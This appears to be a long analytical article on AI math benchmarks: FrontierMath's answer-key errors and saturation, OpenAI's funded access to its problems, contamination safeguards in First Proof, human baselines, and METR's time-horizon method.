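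FrontierMath's January corrections changed scores unevenly. GPT-5.2 gained two problems at its "high" reasoning setting and one at "xhigh". The tier has 48 private problems, so that one-problem gap is about two percentage points.

Physics benchmarks had similar faults. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that specialists audited 152 cases from three benchmarks built on public sources and traced 148 of them to errors in the benchmark or grader. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection written by experts, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit and Claude Fable 5 from 47.0% to 75.7%, which widened the gap between them from 0.3 points to 3. An audit of only the answers marked wrong could raise scores but not lower them, so answers marked correct need checking too.

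Wrong keys can also make models seem to have reached their limit. In October 2025, Epoch AI asked whether GPT-5 would eventually solve every FrontierMath problem with unlimited attempts. It reported that the model seemed to level off below 50%, and that all models together had solved 57% of the problems (posts reproduced in Lightnews, 2025). Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* adds that 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved.

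The later audit left 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 unchanged, which is also 57%. The match could be a coincidence, since some errors would not have stopped a model from getting credit, and the models of 2025 surely failed on some problems that had no errors. But wrong answers in the key probably caused part of the ceiling on scores.

### From under 2% to 98%

When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, the best score on it was under 2%. According to henry, the mathematician Terence Tao had looked at some of the problems and thought AI might not solve the hardest ones for several years. Epoch AI once suggested on its page of sample problems that some might go unsolved by AI for decades.

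Epoch AI published the Tier 4 scores below, including the one for GPT-5 Pro. The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro come from its pages on the original version, and others come from its article *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The remaining figures are henry's.

| Model | Version of the benchmark | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
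| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Version 2 | 83.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Version 2 | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Version 2 | 97.6% |

On the original version of Tiers 1–3, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%. In November 2025, Epoch AI also began letting models process up to ten times as much text per problem, so even the scores on the original version are not all comparable.

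The jump in the table between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol reflects both better models and a better answer key. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% corresponds to 18 of the 48 private problems. The audit later corrected or removed 17 to 19 of those 48, which leaves about 30 that were sound from the start. If all 18 successes were on sound problems, the model solved about 60% of those, and its score on a clean test would have been nearer 60% than 38%. Repairs would then account for more than a third of the gap between 38% and Astra's 97.6%. This is only a rough estimate. The effect would be smaller if some of the errors didn't lower the model's score, and larger if the repaired problems were easier than the rest.

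OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score". Epoch AI also concluded that the benchmark was saturated in September 2026, after Astra solved the one problem no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI was counting every problem that any model had ever solved, which is a lower bar than a near-perfect score in one run. In January, models had solved 17 of the 48 problems in total, and the best single run had solved 15.

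Tier 4 is saturated by the stricter standard too. Astra's score of 97.6% means it solved 40 of the 41 private problems in version 2, so a better model could beat it by at most one problem. The tier is still somewhat useful for comparing weaker models, since Fable 5 is three problems behind Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is six behind. Tiers 1–3 are easier by design and are probably close to saturation as well. To find problems that the best models still fail, Epoch AI has turned to unsolved problems, including the Erdős conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. Lean checks solutions to these conjectures, so no one needs to store an answer.

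## Keeping the problems out of the models' reach

A stored answer can also leak. Suppose a model can solve 30 of 100 problems unaided, but a random 20 of them were in its training data along with their solutions. If it reproduces those 20 solutions perfectly, it scores 20 plus 30% of the other 80, or 44. Someone who saw only the score would think the model was much better than it is.

A problem is contaminated if a model has already seen it, its solution or a near copy. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* describes two benchmarks, LemmaBench and arXivMath, that try to avoid contamination by taking problems from recent papers, but a model with web search may still find those papers. Abouzaid and colleagues therefore wanted questions that a mathematician had solved but never posted online. Otherwise, they argue, it is hard to tell whether a model is good at solving problems or at searching for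 solutions.

Secrecy can fail in several ways. Somebody may post the problem or its solution, or the model's developer may have a copy because it paid for the benchmark. Testers usually have to send the problem to the developer's computers, which may store it. An old paper may also contain most of the solution without the problem's author knowing.

A leak doesn't always help a model. Martin Hairer, who wrote a question for the first batch of First Proof, had posted a very short sketch of the proof on his homepage. OpenAI's model quoted the sketch and wrongly described it as a detailed proof, so it still had no acceptable solution.

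### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

To prevent leaks of the FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI had contributors sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to email about the problems or work on them in shared online editors. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, most contributors seem to have assumed that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch AI would run the tests.

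OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, but Epoch AI did not mention OpenAI when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath; no earlier model had passed 2%. On the same day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark" but did not mention that OpenAI had access to the problems. Epoch AI confirmed that access in January, after the LessWrong post, which Fortune (2025) attributes to one of Epoch AI's contractors.

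Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming its funder until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI had told some contributors that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

Several readers urged Epoch AI to get that promise in writing. One contributor replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because outsiders could not check it and people often train on data without noticing.

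Others were more concerned about repeated testing than about training. A company with its own copy can run the benchmark on many small experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score. Its later models are then better suited to FrontierMath, even if none has trained on the problems. OpenAI's competitors could not do the same, because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with them.

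The critics also questioned whether Epoch AI had a held-out set, meaning problems kept from OpenAI for independent tests. Besiroglu wrote as if one existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said it was still in development. Glazer believed OpenAI's score but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it yet. He promised an "airtight" test on problems to which OpenAI would have had "zero prior exposure", as quoted by Roger Montti in Search Engine Journal.

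Epoch AI then announced a weaker arrangement. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI would receive the statements of 50 held-out problems but not their solutions. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the problems. He compared the company to a rich pupil who gets the exam questions early and can hire help to prepare the answers.

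In the post that announced the 50 held-out problems, Epoch AI also conceded that it had always been free under its contract to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. It promised to tell future contributors, before they took part, who funded the work and who had access to the data. This addressed the complaint about secrecy but not the worry that OpenAI could use the benchmark to guide its research.

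### Scores on shared and held-out problems

Epoch AI later published the exact split for the private problems in the benchmark's original version.

| | Private problems | OpenAI has the problem and solution | OpenAI has only the problem | OpenAI has neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

Romer's objection applies to the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, but not to the 20 in Tier 4. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

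If OpenAI's models had benefited from the company's access, they should do better on the shared problems than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI has published figures for three of these models, all on the original version of the benchmark. The figures for GPT-5 Pro count every problem it solved in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Part of the benchmark | Shared problems solved | Held-out problems solved |
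|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch AI saw no evidence of over-fitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results, and reported that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant. The scores make wholesale memorisation very unlikely, because GPT-5.4 Pro failed on 21 of the 28 Tier 4 problems whose solutions OpenAI had. A model that had memorised the stored answers would have been marked correct on nearly all of them, including the ones where the answer key was wrong.

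A smaller advantage is harder to rule out. All three models did much better on the held-out part of Tier 4, which suggests that those 20 problems are easier for AI. If so, the difference in difficulty could hide some benefit from access. A comparison with a model from a company without access could help check this. For example, if a Google model scored 15% on the shared problems and 55% on the held-out ones, a gap of 40 points, then GPT-5.4 Pro's gap of 30 points would suggest that access had helped it. Epoch AI's posts on these three models don't include that comparison.

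In Tiers 1–3 the difference goes the other way, with GPT-5.4 Pro scoring ten points higher on the shared problems. With only 53 held-out problems, the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points, so the true effect could be anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. OpenAI also had the problem statements for both groups, so any benefit from studying the statements alone would raise both scores and not show up in the comparison.

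Testing also exposes the held-out problems. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so it had to send all 48 private Tier 4 problems, but not their solutions, to OpenAI's servers. Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about whether a company would search its logs for benchmark problems. One thought such a search somewhat unlikely because employees might object or report it.

### First Proof's single use of each problem

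First Proof needs to keep its problems secret only until the test is over. For the first batch, in February 2026, the organisers published the questions with encrypted answers and released the answers about a week later. They ran the tests for the next two batches themselves and published the problems, the human and AI solutions, the referee reports and the systems' logs within two weeks of each test.

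The riskiest stage is the preliminary trial on current models. For the first batch, the organisers turned off the setting that lets companies train on users' chats, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. The organisers read Google's terms as allowing the company to keep any chat seen by a human reviewer for up to three years.

For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues required zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not store the question or the model's reply. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system outside these trials. These safeguards still depended on trusting the providers, but the trials ended on 30 April and the real test began on 28 May, which left little time for a leaked problem to get into a new model's training data.

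The models in these trials had no web search, and Gilbert reports that they invented references. Some participants had the impression that the proofs were more often correct without the web. Without search, the trials were probably worse at revealing whether somebody had already published a solution, although they did expose the two candidates that the organisers dropped.

The organisers also tried to limit conflicts of interest. Contributors to the second batch had to agree not to work or consult for AI companies while taking part, a commitment that ran from March to September 2026. The first batch had no outside funding. For the second, First Proof asked companies whose systems it was considering for the test to make unrestricted donations, and Anthropic and OpenAI donated. The money helps pay for writing problems and assessing solutions, including modest research funding for each referee,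 but does not pay the editorial board or the directors.

The companies whose systems are tested therefore help pay for the test, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. But First Proof named the donors when it published the results, and anyone can now inspect the problems and the grading. Gilbert compares the wider situation to drug companies sponsoring academics, or even designing the trials of their own drugs. The contributors she met debated whether they should be paid, since their problems are valuable to AI companies.

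The main drawback of First Proof's approach is that each batch uses up ten problems. The next batch, planned for the first half of January 2027, will be the fourth in less than a year. Suitable problems take a long time to collect, and the second and third batches each needed about 30 expert referees.

New problems also make it harder to measure progress. ProofCouncil solved two more problems in the third batch than in the second, but the third batch may have been easier or harder. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey co-written by developers of one of the second-batch systems, warns against pooling the two batches into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. With FrontierMath, researchers can test old and new models on the same problems, as long as those problems stay secret.

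A published batch is less useful for testing later systems. Jiang and colleagues tried their system Ansatz on the third batch after its release, so they had to run it offline. They also removed the authors' statements about the problems, which could have given away the answers. Ansatz therefore had less help from the literature than three of the five systems in the official test, which had used web search when no solutions had been published. Even an offline test is contaminated if the model has trained on the published solutions.

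Open problems have no known solutions that could leak, but a benchmark of open problems shrinks as AI solves them. Epoch AI charges for access to the verifiers for its open problems, partly to pay for new problems. In contrast to its arrangement with OpenAI, it commits to granting access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity".

### The 2011 preprint

Keeping a problem secret also doesn't stop a model from using a relevant paper that the problem's author missed. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI found that the model appeared to have used a 2011 preprint to skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

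Epoch AI allowed this. When it tested GPT-5 Pro, it explained that models may use web search on FrontierMath because the problems are not public and the rules allow looking up papers. But the solution is evidence of a different ability from the one the problem's author meant to test.

A model can reach a correct solution by copying, recombining or deriving. Copying means reproducing a solution it has seen to the same problem or a near copy. Recombining means working out how to fit together published results that were not written for this problem. Deriving means finding an argument that is not in any source it has seen. Most solutions, by people as well as by AI, probably mix recombining and deriving.

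The 2011 case looks mostly like recombining. The model had to recognise that the preprint was relevant and then do whatever work the preprint left undone. Nothing in Epoch AI's account suggests that the preprint contained the problem itself.

An AI solution to Tamara Kolda's question in the first First Proof batch, about a faster way to solve a large system of equations, is closer to copying. It was more efficient than her own solution and contained an idea she had missed. In Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, she explains that she suspected a published source only because two AI systems gave similar solutions. Neither cited a source, but she searched and found the main idea in an earlier paper. If only one system had solved the problem, she might have credited it with the idea.

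Turning off web search does not establish where a model's idea came from. Joe Kileel's question in the same batch extended a theorem from a paper he had co-written in 2024. The best AI answer came from a run whose prompt told the model not to search the web. It used the same equations as Kileel but gave a different proof that they worked. The model may have derived that proof itself, or it may have learned some of the ideas from the 2024 paper during training.

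Milojević and Sudakov's problem about random sums, in the second batch, gives better evidence of deriving. Their main idea was to connect it to a known conjecture, which let them use an existing theorem. ProofCouncil missed this way of recombining known results, so it did not obtain their result for very small probabilities. It proved the inequality for other values, including a family that the referees judged to be new, so it probably derived something that Milojević and Sudakov had not.

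If a private benchmark stays secret, it can rule out copying from its own solutions, but it can't show whether a model recombined existing arguments or derived a new one. Holding out some of the problems doesn't help, because a model can draw on an old preprint whether or not the problem was shared. A correct final answer doesn't show where the method came from, so someone has to read the model's work. First Proof's published logs make this easier, but they can't show everything a model learned in training.

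Epoch AI says that Tier 4 problems can take experts weeks, but an expert who already knew the 2011 preprint could have skipped much of the work on this one.

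## How long people take to solve the problems

The time a problem takes depends on who is trying to solve it. Benchmark makers have mostly asked each problem's author to imagine a suitable person and guess how long that person would take. They have only occasionally timed real people working on the problems.

### FrontierMath's ratings in hours

Each author of a FrontierMath problem also estimates its difficulty. A summary on the website systems-analysis.ru lists three estimates: the level of background knowledge required (such as undergraduate or graduate), the hours an expert would need to find the key idea, and the hours needed to carry it out.

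Separating the time needed to find the idea from the time needed to compute the answer is useful because two problems with the same total can differ in how much solve times vary. Suppose authors rate two problems at eight hours each. The first needs seven hours for the idea and one for the computation, and the second needs one hour for the idea and seven for the computation. Most experts would finish the second in about a day, since they would know what to do after the first hour. On the first, one expert might find the idea within minutes and another might never find it, so "seven hours" is at best the middle of a very wide range.

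Authors can't easily guess how long their problems would take other people to solve. They can time the computation by doing it, but an author who builds a problem around a result from their own research never has to search for the idea. Ideas tend to look obvious to people who already have them, so the guesses are probably too low more often than too high.

Hindsight also affects anyone who judges a problem's difficulty by its finished proof. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said on Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours* in January 2026 that looking at the proof may often be the best way to judge difficulty. But he called this "a little dangerous" when the solver is a model, because people can always decide afterwards that the problem wasn't so hard.

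The rated hours exclude the time it takes to learn the background. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the research-level problems for Besiroglu and colleagues and said that none were really in his area and that they looked like "things I had no idea how to solve". If a specialist could solve one of them in six hours, a rating of six hours would be correct even if Gowers needed two months of reading before he could start.

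Reviewers assess the ratings as well as the answers, but their approval is weak evidence that a rating is right. After second reviews of a random sample, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that about 5% of problems had errors, but the 2026 audit found errors in 42%. A wrong rating is even easier to miss than a wrong answer, because checking it requires finding an expert who doesn't know the solution and timing them.

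Epoch AI's public descriptions of how long the problems take also vary. On its page for the corrected Tier 4, it says that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics multiple hours, and that the hardest take multiple days. In its post on GPT-5 Pro, it said that Tier 4 problems take weeks. Estimates of the hours of human work that a Tier 4 score represents will therefore differ several-fold, depending on which description is used.

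### Guesses for problems nobody has solved

Epoch AI asked contributors to *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, its collection of unsolved problems, how long the mathematician most capable of solving each problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of success. For the 14 problems in the first release, in January 2026, answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Contributors generally warned that these guesses might be no better than noise, but Epoch AI thought such a large range still gave it "at least a bit of information".

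A mathematician with one free day a week would need 15 months to do three months of full-time work, which is about 65 working days.

Readers of the problem pages may not notice these conditions. One page, *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, gives 1–3 months as a rough guess of how long "an expert human" would need. That label doesn't mention full-time work or a 50% chance. According to the page, about ten mathematicians knew the problem well, and 5–10 had made a serious attempt to solve it.

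Those failed attempts offer a rough check on the guess. Suppose the best-suited mathematician has a 50% chance of solving the problem in two months and, if it remains unsolved, the same chance in each further two months. If seven equally good mathematicians had each worked on it for two months, the chance that all of them failed would be 1 in 128. If each had spent only two weeks, the chance would be about 30%. A guess of 1–3 months is therefore plausible if the earlier attempts were short or were made by people less suited to the problem than the imagined expert. Across the collection, contributors reported from 2–4 to 50–100 serious attempts, but these counts are of limited use without knowing how long the attempts lasted.

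An open problem may also have no solution of the kind the benchmark asks for. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, are unsolvable as posed. This affects the time estimates because the question leaves open whether the guess should assume that a solution exists. Suppose the best mathematician would have a 50% chance of finding an existing solution within a year, and the same chance in each later year if it hasn't been found. If the chance that a solution exists is only 80%, the overall chance of success reaches 50% after 17 months. If it is 60%, this takes 31 months, and if it is 50%, the overall chance never reaches 50%.

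For the hypergraph problem, the contributor put the chance that it was solvable at 95–99%, so this correction would be tiny. The contributor also rated a solution "moderately interesting", the lowest of the four levels, but Epoch AI removed the problem in July 2026 after deciding that it fell below that level. Specialists can evidently misjudge the importance of a problem in their own field, and they have less practice at estimating how long one takes to solve.

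### Four and a half hours at MIT

Epoch AI measured human performance on FrontierMath at a contest at MIT on 30 March 2025. In its invitation, *FrontierMath competition*, Epoch AI promised every participant $150, and the winning team later received $1,000. About forty people took part. Some had PhDs, and others were undergraduates with very strong contest records.

The participants worked in eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside their team. Epoch AI had picked seven general problems that a good undergraduate could attempt, and sixteen advanced ones in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory to suit the experts attending. It left out an eighth general problem because one of the participants had written it.

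The opponent was OpenAI's o4-mini at its medium reasoning setting.

| | Share solved | Problems out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 4.4 |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% | 5 |
| Solved by at least one team | 35% | 8 |

Most teams scored between 13% and 26%, and the model solved no problem that had defeated all eight teams.

The teams mostly solved the same problems. They averaged 4.4 correct answers each, or about 35 in total, but these covered only eight problems, so on average more than half the teams solved each of those eight. No team solved the other 15. If every problem had been equally hard, with each team having an independent 19% chance on each, the teams would between them have solved about 81% of the problems.

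Eight of the 23 problems needed no more than undergraduate background, and Epoch AI reports that the eight teams between them solved six of those (75%). They therefore solved only two of the 15 that needed more. The contest gives a decent idea of how well strong mathematicians do on FrontierMath's more accessible problems, but very little idea of how long the others take.

The teams had too little time to show how long people take to solve FrontierMath problems. A team of five had 22.5 person-hours for 23 problems, or just under one person-hour per problem, compared with an hour and a half for an IMO contestant. Participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem, whereas o4-mini took between 5 and 20 minutes on each. Epoch AI says a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist multiple hours, so a team capable of solving most of the 23 could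 still have run out of time after solving five. Epoch AI thought it very possible that people would do much better with more time.

### Adjusting the human score

Epoch AI put a fair human baseline for these 23 problems at 20–30%, between the teams' average score of 19% and their combined score of 35%. The average probably understates what a fully staffed team could do, because none of the eight teams had experts in all four advanced fields. The combined score overstates human performance because it gives people eight attempts and the model one.

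Epoch AI then tried to estimate a baseline for the whole benchmark, which at the time consisted of Tiers 1–3. Tier 3 made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of FrontierMath, so Epoch AI weighted each tier's score by that tier's share of the full benchmark.

| | Contest score | After weighting by tier |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% | about 37% |
| Solved by at least one team | 35% | 52% |

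Based on this, Epoch AI chose 30–50% as the most informative human baseline, though it acknowledged doubts about the method. The same weighting gives o4-mini a score of 37%, but the model scored 19% when Epoch AI ran it on the full benchmark.

The weighting makes the adjusted scores depend heavily on three contest problems, the only ones from Tier 2, which makes up 40% of the full benchmark. Each is worth 13 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a Tier 3 problem. Epoch AI suspected that the easier contest problems were unusually easy for their tiers. If that inflated the human scores as much as the model's, the adjusted figures of 30% and 52% should be closer to 15% and 27%.

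The contest also took place more than a year before Epoch AI corrected the answer key. If its problems had errors at the same rate as the rest of Tiers 1–3, about ten of the 23 were faulty, and a team could have solved one of those correctly without getting credit.

Epoch AI expected AI to move clearly past 30–50% by the end of 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached the top of that range on the uncorrected Tiers 1–3. The corrected Tier 4 is harder than anything in the contest, yet the lowest of the five scores on it in the comparison OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra is 73.2%, for Claude Opus 5. Even if the human baseline were twice as high as Epoch AI thought, it would be hard to argue that a team of mathematicians could match these models in an afternoon.

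### Students ahead of researchers

Son and colleagues held a similar contest for their benchmark Soohak, with five teams of five people. Teams again had 4.5 hours, but there were 79 problems, 30 of them from the difficult Challenge set. Each team therefore had about 17 person-minutes per problem. The teams' combined score, which counts every problem solved by at least one team, was 50.6%. Gemini 3 Pro solved 60.8% with a single attempt at each problem. It was the only model to beat the combined score, though several beat the best single team.

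A team of researchers with PhDs in mathematics and computer science finished behind two teams of mathematics undergraduates who had competed at the IMO. Son and colleagues attribute this to the format rather than a difference in ability, because a short contest rewards quick solutions and a wide range of topics gives specialists little chance to use what they know best.

Litt likewise expected professional mathematicians to need longer than the best school pupils for many IMO problems. He thought they would be less motivated and would experiment more widely, whereas contestants run through a limited set of known techniques. If he is right, "expert time" is ambiguous even for a single problem, because the person who knows the most mathematics may not be the fastest.

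The researchers would probably have done better with a month and five problems in their own fields. FrontierMath's ratings assume roughly those conditions, so the ratings and the contest results can't confirm each other, because they describe different people doing different work.

Motivation and working habits affected the Soohak scores too. Participants tended to skip long problems with heavy notation, even when they were not especially hard, while the models' effort was similar for problems of any length. The organisers did not fully standardise the conditions, and teams that shared a room seemed more engaged than people working in isolation. The strongest team divided up the work and checked each other's answers, whereas the team with two IMO gold medallists mostly worked in parallel. Because only one team used each method, this is weak evidence that checking helps.

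### Counting the hours

Solve times are ambiguous when people work in groups. Suppose a team of five solves a problem an hour after starting the contest. The solution took one hour of work if one member solved it alone while the other four worked on other problems, but five hours if all five worked on it, even if four of them followed ideas that led nowhere. Those four hours count because nobody knew beforehand which idea would work.

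For research problems, it is also hard to say when somebody is working. Litt said that mathematicians do sometimes wake up in the night with a problem solved, but typically only after it has been on their minds for months. A mathematician might spend 20 hours at her desk on a problem over four months, then see the answer on a walk. A benchmark editor could not work out from either figure how long she would have needed working full time. If she needed time away from the problem, she might have made no progress by working those 20 hours in a single week.

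Epoch AI's question to its contributors is hard to answer because they know how long colleagues have worked on problems alongside teaching and other projects, and they have to convert that into full-time months. Scaling by the share of the week spent on research assumes that ideas arrive in proportion to the hours worked, but full-time work may produce more or fewer ideas per hour.

Human solve times are also becoming harder to measure, because fewer mathematicians work without AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. A contest can ban AI for an afternoon, as both of these did, but researchers who report how long a theorem took them in 2026 may be reporting how long it took with AI.

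### Attempts that end without a solution

Leaving out the people who fail causes the most serious error in human solve times. In an invented example, ten experts each try two problems and give up on a problem if they haven't solved it after 40 hours. All ten solve problem A, in 12 hours on average. Only three solve problem B, in 5, 10 and 15 hours. If only the solvers are counted, B's average is 10 hours, so it looks easier than A even though seven experts failed to solve it.

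| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who solved it | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Average time of those who solved it | 12 hours | 10 hours |
| Total time spent by all ten | 120 hours | 310 hours |
| Time spent per solution | 12 hours | 103 hours |

Experts who solved problem B took slightly less time on average than those who solved problem A. These averages leave out 280 hours of work by the seven people who failed. With those hours included, a solution to B takes more than eight times as much work as a solution to A.

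If the seven would have solved B at a steady rate had they carried on, 103 hours is a reasonable estimate of the average time needed, and half of all experts would finish within about 72 hours. But the three who succeeded may have known a trick that the others would never have found, in which case extra time would not have helped. The data directly show only that fewer than half of these experts solved B within 40 hours, so the median time is above 40 hours, which is still far more informative than an average of 10.

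Solve times reported by problem authors leave out failed attempts. *Riemann-Bench* reports that its problems took weeks, but those times come only from authors who succeeded, several of whom thought their own graduate students and colleagues would struggle. If an author gave up on a question after two months, there was no answer to submit, so the question could not enter the benchmark. The times reported by First Proof's contributors also come from successful work. The contests did record failures, with eight teams leaving 15 problems unsolved.

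Solve times from a large public competition avoid some of these problems but introduce others. Project Euler is a website that publishes puzzles combining mathematics and programming. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) takes its human times from the five fastest solvers of each puzzle published between May 2025 and April 2026. The clock starts when a puzzle is published, so someone who first looks at it two days later has two days added to their time. Using only the five fastest solvers excludes most late starters, though some of the five may have used AI.

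This choice is the study's largest stated limitation, because it samples only the quickest people. It also makes the result depend on how many people take part. Suppose 1,000 people solve a puzzle in a median time of ten hours, with about one in six taking less than 3 hours 20 minutes and one in six taking more than 30 hours. If the logarithms of the times are normally distributed, the fifth-fastest person takes about 35 minutes. With 10,000 equally able people, the fifth-fastest takes about 16 minutes.

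## Turning solve times into a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in 2025 to turn human solve times for software tasks into a measure of AI ability. A 50% time horizon of four hours means the system has an even chance of solving a task that takes a skilled person four hours. It doesn't mean the system can work alone for four hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

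### Timing people and fitting a curve

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) started with 170 tasks from software engineering and related research. One of the shortest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks is to rewrite a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster.

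Skilled professionals with about five years' experience then made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for its successful attempts. For example, if two successful attempts took 2 hours and 8 hours, the human time is 4 hours. Researchers had to guess the times for 21 tasks.

Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR describes this with a curve:

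p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the AI solves a task, t is the task's human time, and h is the AI's 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The function exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The logarithm log₂ counts doublings, so the step from one hour to two is as big as the step from eight hours to sixteen. If t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half.

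A computer tries different values of h and β and keeps the pair that makes the observed successes and failures most likely. METR sometimes writes the formula with natural logarithms, which changes the value of β but not the curve.

Each time the human time doubles, the odds of success (successes per failure) shrink by a factor of e to the power β. That factor is about 2.7 if β is 1 and about 1.6 if β is 0.5. For an AI with a horizon of four hours, the curve gives these success rates:

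| Human time | Success if β = 1 | Success if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 73% | 62% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 27% | 38% |
| 16 hours | 12% | 27% |

The 80% horizon is the human time t at which the curve passes through 80%. The odds of success there are 4 to 1, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. This gives t = h × 2^(−1.386/β). If the 50% horizon h is 4 hours, the 80% horizon is about 1.5 hours when β is 1 and about 35 minutes when β is 0.5. Two AIs can therefore have the same 50% horizon while one is much more reliable on short tasks. On METR's software tasks β averages roughly 0.6, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

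### What wrong human times do to the curve

Suppose the human times are all guesses, each three times too long. The AI still solves the same tasks, but a 4-hour task now counts as a 12-hour one. The curve moves to the right, so an AI with a true horizon of 4 hours appears to have a 12-hour horizon. Its 80% horizon also triples, while its β stays the same.

Since every AI's horizon triples, the growth rate doesn't change either. But forecasts of when AI will reach a given horizon will be too early. If horizons double every 131 days, a threefold error makes the forecast date about seven months too early.

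Overestimating solve times only for the longest tasks is worse. The best models' horizons depend on those tasks, so progress would look faster than it is. In research mathematics the bias may go the other way, since authors probably tend to underestimate solve times.

Random errors have a different effect. Imagine an AI that solves every task that truly takes less than four hours and no others. Half of the guessed times are right, a quarter are four times too long and a quarter are four times too short. If there are equally many tasks at every length, the results look like this:

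| Length of task | Solved, using true times | Solved, using guessed times |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 100% | 100% |
| 2 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 8 hours | 0% | 25% |
| 32 hours | 0% | 0% |

The AI fails some tasks labelled "2 hours" that really take eight, and solves some labelled "8 hours" that really take two. This flattens the curve. It still crosses 50% at around four hours, but the 80% horizon falls from about four hours to less than two.

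METR's human times contain a lot of random error. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts were within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of guesses were within a factor of four. These errors can inflate the 50% horizons of the best models, because the tasks that look longest are often ones whose times are too high. A rough correction reduced the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

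### METR's results for software

Kwa and colleagues first reported in March 2025 that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In their figures, it rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3.

In January 2026, METR released a larger set of 228 tasks. On these tasks, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024, compared with 165 and 109 days on the old set. Individual models' horizons changed more. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs.

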